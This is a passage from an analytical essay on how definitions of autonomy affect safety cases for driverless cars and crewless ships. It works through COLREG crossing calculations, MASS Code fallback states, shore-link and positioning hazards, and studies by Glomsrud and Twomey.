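RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident. This is a narrower aim than safety, because the car can still be in an accident that someone else causes. A pedestrian who steps out against a red signal may be to blame for the collision, but a safety case that covered only accidents caused by the car would leave out a common and foreseeable way for people to get hurt.

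### Whether a competent safety case needs the word

A sceptic could reply that assessors never work from a definition alone, and that any competent safety case covers the same hazards whatever "autonomous" means. The University of York comes close to this position when it says its guidance won't depend on whether people regard a machine as automatic or autonomous.

Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that the definition changes little in the safety case. SACE counts a capability as autonomous even if a person has to monitor it and intervene, so the method doesn't exclude supervised cars. McDermid and colleagues require the safe operating concept to cover loss of communications, even though York's definition doesn't mention it. They also advise focusing on risk instead of labels, because cars that share control with a driver may be more dangerous than cars that need no driver.

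Abeywickrama and colleagues define autonomy as operating "independently from external control", but this doesn't seem to have led the regulators and other participants at their workshop to exclude external influences from safety cases. They asked for evidence that operators can intervene, for protection against cyberattack and for explicit assumptions about the machine's environment.

But the word "competent" lets the sceptic dismiss any counterexample. If an assessor forgets the remote office because the company calls its car autonomous, the sceptic can say that the assessor was incompetent.

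SACE shows how the word can affect an analysis. In stage 2, Hawkins and colleagues say that a human operator isn't available to deal with unusual situations during autonomous operation, and they tell engineers to analyse the machine's decisions. At the roadworks, though, the remote assistant decides that the car may go round. An engineer who followed stage 2 literally would check how the car carries out her decision, but might not ask whether the pictures she receives arrive late or leave out a cyclist. Stage 1 requires a clear division of responsibilities between people and machine, and stage 7 discusses remote operators, so the engineer would probably notice this gap on a careful reading but might miss it in a hurry.

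McDermid and colleagues say that a driverless car's safe operating concept would include giving way to emergency services. To show that this doesn't always happen, they cite an August 2023 *New York Times* report about a crash in San Francisco between a fire engine and a driverless taxi run by Cruise.

Fire engines may pass red lights or drive on the wrong side of the road. A car that enters a junction on green because it assumes that cross traffic will stop has to drop that assumption when it detects a siren. Three of the four definitions give an assessor some reason to consider the fire engine, and the fourth, about setting goals, doesn't address it. Assessors don't need a better definition to know about fire engines, so the example fits the sceptic's claim. The support is weak, though, because McDermid and colleagues don't analyse the cause, and assessors are least likely to forget a hazard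 this familiar.

Less visible hazards, such as delayed video in a remote office, would test the claim better. Researchers could give several teams of assessors the same description of a car and its remote support, vary only the definition of autonomy, and compare the teams' lists of hazards. If the lists from teams given different definitions differed no more than those from teams given the same definition, the sceptic would be right.

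## What the definition changes in the safety case for a ship

Unlike the car at the crossing, a ship often has time to get help from people ashore during an encounter. If its designers rely on that help, the safety case has to cover the shore staff and radio links as well as the ship.

Traffic rules also work differently for cars and ships. A car must stop at a red light whether or not anyone is crossing. Under the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG), each ship's duty depends on where the other ship is and what it is doing. IMO wants crewless ships to comply with the same convention.

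### A crossing in numbers

Suppose that the crewless ship in the strait is heading due north (000°) at 12 knots. Another motor vessel is 4 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045°, heading due west (270°) at the same speed. If the crewless ship is at the origin, with x pointing east and y pointing north, the other ship is at

(4 sin 45°, 4 cos 45°) ≈ (2.83, 2.83) miles

Relative to the crewless ship, it moves at

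(−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12) knots

This motion points straight at the origin, so the bearing stays at 045° while the distance shrinks. The ships will collide in 2.83/12 ≈ 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes, unless one of them changes course or speed.

Under Rule 15 of COLREG, the crewless ship must keep out of the way because it has the other ship on its starboard side, and it must avoid crossing ahead if it can. Rule 16 requires it to act early and substantially. Rule 17 requires the other ship, called the stand-on ship, to keep its course and speed. The stand-on ship may act once it becomes clear that the crewless ship isn't taking appropriate action, and it must act when the crewless ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

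If the crewless ship turns to 060° at once, its velocity becomes (10.39, 6) knots, and the other ship's relative velocity v becomes (−22.39, −6). The closest distance between them is then

d = |x·v_y − y·v_x| / |v| = 2.83 × (22.39 − 6) / 23.18 ≈ 2.0 miles

The ships reach this distance after about nine minutes, and the crewless ship passes behind the other. If it returned to its northerly course at that moment, the distance would shrink again to 1.7 miles, so the software also has to check the turn back.

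With these courses and speeds, the closest distance is always half the distance at which the crewless ship turns. If it waits five minutes, it passes at 1.3 miles, and if it waits ten, at 0.6 miles. A real ship would pass closer, because the calculation treats the turn as instantaneous.

### What the other ship can do to the result

The calculation so far assumes that the other ship obeys Rule 17 and keeps its course. The table shows what happens if the other ship turns at the same moment as the crewless ship.

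| Other ship's action | Closest distance | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 30° to starboard, to 300° | 2.8 miles | 8 minutes |
| Keeps its course | 2.0 miles | 9 minutes |
| Turns 30° to port, to 240° | 1.0 mile | 10 minutes |
| Turns 60° to port, to 210° | 0 (collision) | 10 minutes |

Rule 17(c) discourages the two port turns. Under the rule, a stand-on ship that acts in a crossing should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on its own port side, which is where the crewless ship is. The last row shows why, as the two 60° turns cancel each other out and the ships collide about four minutes sooner than if neither had turned. In practice, at least one ship would probably detect this and turn again.

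In all four rows, the crewless ship makes the same decision without human control, so it is equally autonomous by York's definition. Yet the result ranges from a comfortable pass to a collision. A safety case that showed only that the software chooses the turn required by COLREG would leave out part of what determines whether the ships collide.

The missing part is an assumption about the other ship. For example, the engineers could claim that the crewless ship will pass at least a mile away provided that the other ship turns no more than about 31° to port, and add a separate argument about larger turns. COLREG requires a safe passing distance but doesn't give a figure, so somebody also has to justify choosing a mile. IMO adds that avoiding one collision shouldn't create another situation with intolerable risk, as might happen if a third vessel lay on the 060° course.

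### Limits for each system and for the whole ship

Under the MASS Code, each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own ODD, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes what the ship can and can't do. The envelope includes the area of operation, the traffic and radio coverage there, the environmental limits, and the division of tasks between people and machines, so it covers both outside influence and outside help.

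The Code distinguishes several conditions that a ship can be in. Fog in the strait can illustrate them:

- In normal operation, the ship is within its envelope. The fog is thin enough for the cameras to work.
- In a degraded state, something has departed from normal, but the ship can still operate within its envelope. The fog blinds the cameras, and the ship continues more slowly on radar.
- In a fallback state, the ship can't stay within its envelope. The radar fails too, so the ship holds position clear of traffic.
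- In an unsafe state, the ship is outside its envelope but hasn't reached a fallback state. It has neither cameras nor radar and is still doing 12 knots.

If the ship deviates beyond its fallback state, for example because the engine fails and it starts to drift, people activate a contingency plan, which might involve a tug.

IMO expects each system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. This can be hard, because a camera image in which fog hides the ships can look much like an image of an empty sea. The system may need a separate measurement of visibility.

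A fallback state should be testable, and it shouldn't harm other ships or create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

The crossing shows why one fallback may not be enough. Suppose the crewless ship is the stand-on ship, heading west, and it loses its radio link just as the give-way ship turns to 060° to pass behind it. If the crewless ship's fallback were stopping, and it could stop instantly, the passing distance would fall from 2.0 miles to 1.0, because the give-way ship's turn was planned for a vessel that would keep moving, as Rule 17 requires.

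Stopping when the link is lost halves the margin in this encounter, though it might be a good response in an empty sea. Completing the encounter before slowing down would be safer, but that requires collision avoidance that works without the link. An assessor who tested the fallback only in an empty sea would not discover the reduced margin.

### When the ship needs its link to shore

The Code's chapter on connectivity treats the link between ship and shore as essential for remote monitoring and control. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the most important messages should have priority when capacity falls. The ship and the shore centre should monitor the link's performance and respond when it deteriorates, if necessary by putting the ship into a fallback state. IMO also wants the machinery to tolerate a lost connection.

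How much detail the safety case needs about the link depends on what the link is used for. If a person ashore is steering, a link failure leaves nobody steering the ship. If software on board chooses the turn to 060° and people ashore only watch, the ship can still turn when the link fails. The failure still matters, because the Code requires people who are prepared to take over, and they can't do so without a link.

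Requirements should also differ between phases of a voyage. A ship at 12 knots covers about 12 metres in two seconds, so a two-second video delay makes little difference when another vessel is 4 miles away. During docking, the same delay to a remote operator's view could cause the ship to hit the quay, even at a much lower speed.

The phrase "single failure in the system" doesn't specify what belongs to the system. Suppose a ship has two aerials that both use the same satellite company. If the system is only the equipment on board, the ship passes, since either aerial can fail without cutting the link. If the system also includes the company, the company's network is a single point of failure. An assessor who thinks of the ship as self-contained may check only the aerials.

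Sometimes the ship has to cut the link deliberately. If an attacker gets into the shore centre, the Code calls for a separate mechanism that shuts down communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control at another location, and the link to the centre stays cut until the centre is secure. A ship designed only to handle faults might reconnect as quickly as possible, which would give the attacker control again.

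### False positions

An autonomous ship also depends on satellite positioning, and interference with it affects crewed ships too. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected interference with its satellite positioning. The incident is a good reason to include this hazard in a safety case, although a suspected cause can't establish how often such interference leads to groundings.

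A gradual error can be harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose a forger makes the crewless ship's reported position drift west at 1 knot. The software corrects by steering east, and after half an hour the ship is half a mile east of where its electronic chart shows it. If the software compares the radar distance to a headland with the distance on the chart, and raises an alert when they differ by 0.2 miles, it could detect the drift after about 12 minutes. This works only if there is a headland in a suitable direction.

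The false position need not affect the turn away from the other ship, because radar measures that ship's distance and bearing directly. But a turn that correctly avoids the other ship could still lead over a shoal, because the chart shows the shoal in the wrong place relative to the ship. An assessor who tested only collision avoidance could miss this danger.

Ships also broadcast their positions by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). IMO has adopted performance standards for a newer radio system, the VHF data exchange system, which should be able to authenticate AIS messages. Authentication can expose a forger posing as another ship, but it doesn't help if a genuine ship has received a false position, because that ship will broadcast the error in a properly authenticated message.

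### What a ferry's contracts assume

Engineers can write down such assumptions for each component. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small part of a passenger ferry's job, avoiding collisions during a crossing. The researchers come from the classification society DNV, the company Zeabuz and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

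Each component has a contract that lists its guarantees and assumptions. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. Its overall guarantee is to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles, and most of the work falls to a motion planner that tells the positioning system where to go next. The planner assumes that:

- somebody has given it a valid route and a safe minimum distance
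- it receives the estimated and predicted positions, speeds, headings and sizes of all obstacles, to an agreed accuracy
- it receives the ferry's own position and movement, to an agreed accuracy
- the positioning system moves the ferry as instructed, to an agreed accuracy.

Engineers then check that no component assumes more than another guarantees. If the planner needs obstacle positions to within 10 metres and the sensing system guarantees only 20, their contracts are incompatible. Engineers can improve the sensors or redesign the planner to allow for the larger error, perhaps by increasing the safe distance.

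The sensing system accounts for other vessels by assuming "properties and behaviours of obstacles relevant for the location". The ferry's guarantee depends heavily on this assumption, because a ferry that can only change speed can't keep its distance from someone who keeps approaching. A kayaker paddling at 3 knots towards a stationary ferry covers 50 metres in about half a minute, and the ferry may have no speed that gets it out of his way. The guarantee therefore can't hold for every obstacle, and the safety case must set out how people in that harbour are likely to behave and what happens when they behave differently.

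Glomsrud and colleagues produced contracts for five parts of the arrangement and a list of the evidence needed, including field trials and simulation. They left the ferry's own assumptions about its environment for later iterations. They report no simulation results, so the study doesn't measure how safe the ferry is.

Their discussion of simulation is still useful because they ask how a contract can determine which situations to simulate, how to judge the results, and how closely the simulator must match reality. They describe all three as ongoing research. If every other ship in the simulator obeyed Rule 17, the ship crossing the strait could pass every encounter without being tested against a port turn, the most dangerous case in the earlier table.

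### A safety case that includes the shore

The ferry's contracts focus on the vessel. In his University of York doctoral thesis, *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, Twomey (2025) argues that the unit to assess is the whole "maritime autonomous infrastructure" rather than the vessel alone. This includes the vessel, the shore centre, the communication links, the people involved, port services such as pilots and vessel traffic services, and the emergency services. Its membership can change during a voyage, for example when the ship enters a port.

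People can show that a conventional ship is acceptably safe largely by complying with detailed rules. Twomey argues that there is no comprehensive set of such rules for crewless operation, so the people involved first have to work out the requirements and then show that they have dealt with the hazards. He finds York's SACE method useful but notes that it assumes "a systems safety process is already in place". He says these processes are fragmented or don't exist in shipping.

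One of his four case studies is a fire alarm in a shore centre. Everyone has to leave, and the fire brigade decides when they may return. The effect on the ship depends on who was steering:

| Arrangement | Effect of the evacuation, according to Twomey |
|---|---|
| Crew on board, centre only monitors | No effect on the ship's safety |
| No crew, people ashore steer | Control may be lost unless another operator or software on board takes over |
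| No crew, software on board steers | No effect on the ship's safety, though people may be unable to monitor it or intervene |

In the second arrangement, Twomey says that the design must allow time to evacuate, transfer control and confirm the transfer. Suppose that, in the crossing, the alarm sounds when the ships are 4 miles apart, and that evacuation takes two minutes, the transfer five and the checks three. If the new operator then turns to 060° immediately, the ships pass 0.6 miles apart. If she first needs three minutes to understand the situation, they pass about 0.16 miles (300 metres) apart, even with an instantaneous turn.

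By then the other ship should have acted under Rule 17. But if the crewless ship's safety case relied on that, it would depend on another company's crew to make up for a fire in the operator's own office.

The last row of the table understates the risk for a ship under the MASS Code. The software can still turn the ship, but the evacuation may leave it without the standby operators that the Code requires. If the safety case relies on an operator for the few encounters the software can't resolve, the fire removes that safeguard without reaching the ship.

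Twomey identifies other hazards that an assessment of the vessel alone might miss:

- An engineer on board may be working on a pump that a remote operator starts and stops. If the operator has to leave the centre, the engineer needs to know at once.
- A crewless ship that drifts may need a tug, but its collision avoidance system could try to move away from the tug. Someone may have to disable the system first.
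- On a conventional ship, colleagues are likely to notice when an officer becomes unwell. Remote operators go home after each shift, which could make this harder to spot.

The tug example counts against the view that freedom from outside influence makes a ship safer, because the software is keeping help away while doing what its designers intended.

Twomey concludes that his models work well on the case studies and that conventional methods would be unlikely to find the same risks. He gives good reasons to expect this, but he doesn't test it directly by having separate teams assess the same ship with different methods. He had outside specialists review the models, which is useful evidence that the models make sense to experts but not that they prevent accidents.

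He acknowledges that the fallback states in his case studies still need validation under real conditions, and that the link remains a single point of failure for a remotely controlled ship unless its designers find a way round this. He also doesn't settle who should produce the evidence and keep it up to date. This could be a serious problem if the shipowner, the operator of the shore centre and the satellite company each assume that one of the others will do it.

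### The same ship under four definitions

The table repeats the car's comparison for the ship, again supposing that an assessor relied on each definition alone.

| What autonomy means | Likely boundary of the assured system | Hazard it brings to notice | Hazard it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding without human control | Sensors and software that choose the turn | The software turns too late | A fire empties the shore centre |
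| Independence from everything outside | The ship and whatever it turns out to need | The satellite link fails | The other ship turns to port |
| Setting one's own goals | Software that could change the destination or the limits | The ship extends its own envelope | Most hazards in the crossing |
| Independence from someone, for some task | Every party and task on the assessor's list | The ship can't ensure a safe pass by itself | One storm disables several items on the list |

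As with the car, York's definition may lead an assessor to leave out the people ashore. An assessor who tests whether the ship is independent would find them quickly. But she might overlook the other ship, because the crewless ship doesn't seem to need anything from it, even though it depends on the other ship not turning 60° to port.

The third definition is again a reminder to check that the software can't change the ship's goal or limits without approval, but it is little help in assessing the safety of two ships 4 miles apart.

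The fourth definition fits the crossing best, because it separates the choice of a turn from the safe pass that the turn is meant to achieve. Its weakness, as with the car, is that one cause can affect several entries. A storm can push the ship towards the limit of its envelope, where the software is most likely to need help, and weaken the satellite link at the same time. IMO therefore asks for protection, mainly through independent layers, against foreseeable events that affect more than one system.

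A competent assessor might find all these hazards under any of the definitions, as the sceptic argued about the car. That argument is harder to defend for a ship, because so much of what keeps it safe is not on board but in an office or a satellite network that may belong to another company.

### What the master answers for

None of the four definitions changes the master's responsibility under the MASS Code, which applies in every mode of operation. In the crossing, she remains responsible even if the software chose the turn and the other ship's actions made it fail. Similarly, under Rule 2 of COLREG, nothing in the rules excuses a ship, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting them.

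She can't choose every turn, so her responsibility has to rest largely on what she can check. She approves the voyage plan and should have access to the ship's alerts at all times. To judge whether the ship should enter a busy strait, she also needs to know what the safety case assumes, such as how large a port turn by another ship the software can handle. If only the engineers have that figure, she is responsible for a risk she can't judge.

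The master's duties also extend to people who have nothing to do with the voyage. IMO requires a plan that lets the master help people in distress, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a way for anyone taken on board to talk to the shore centre. If the master diverts the ship to a life raft, outsiders have changed where it goes, and the safety case should treat such a diversion as something the ship must be able to do.

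Responsibility can pass from one master to another during a voyage, and the new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. In the crossing, a handover that began at 4 miles and took ten minutes would use up most of the time available for the turn. A company could avoid this by forbidding routine handovers while the ship is on a collision course with another, and by keeping a second master ready in case a fire or an illness makes a handover necessary.
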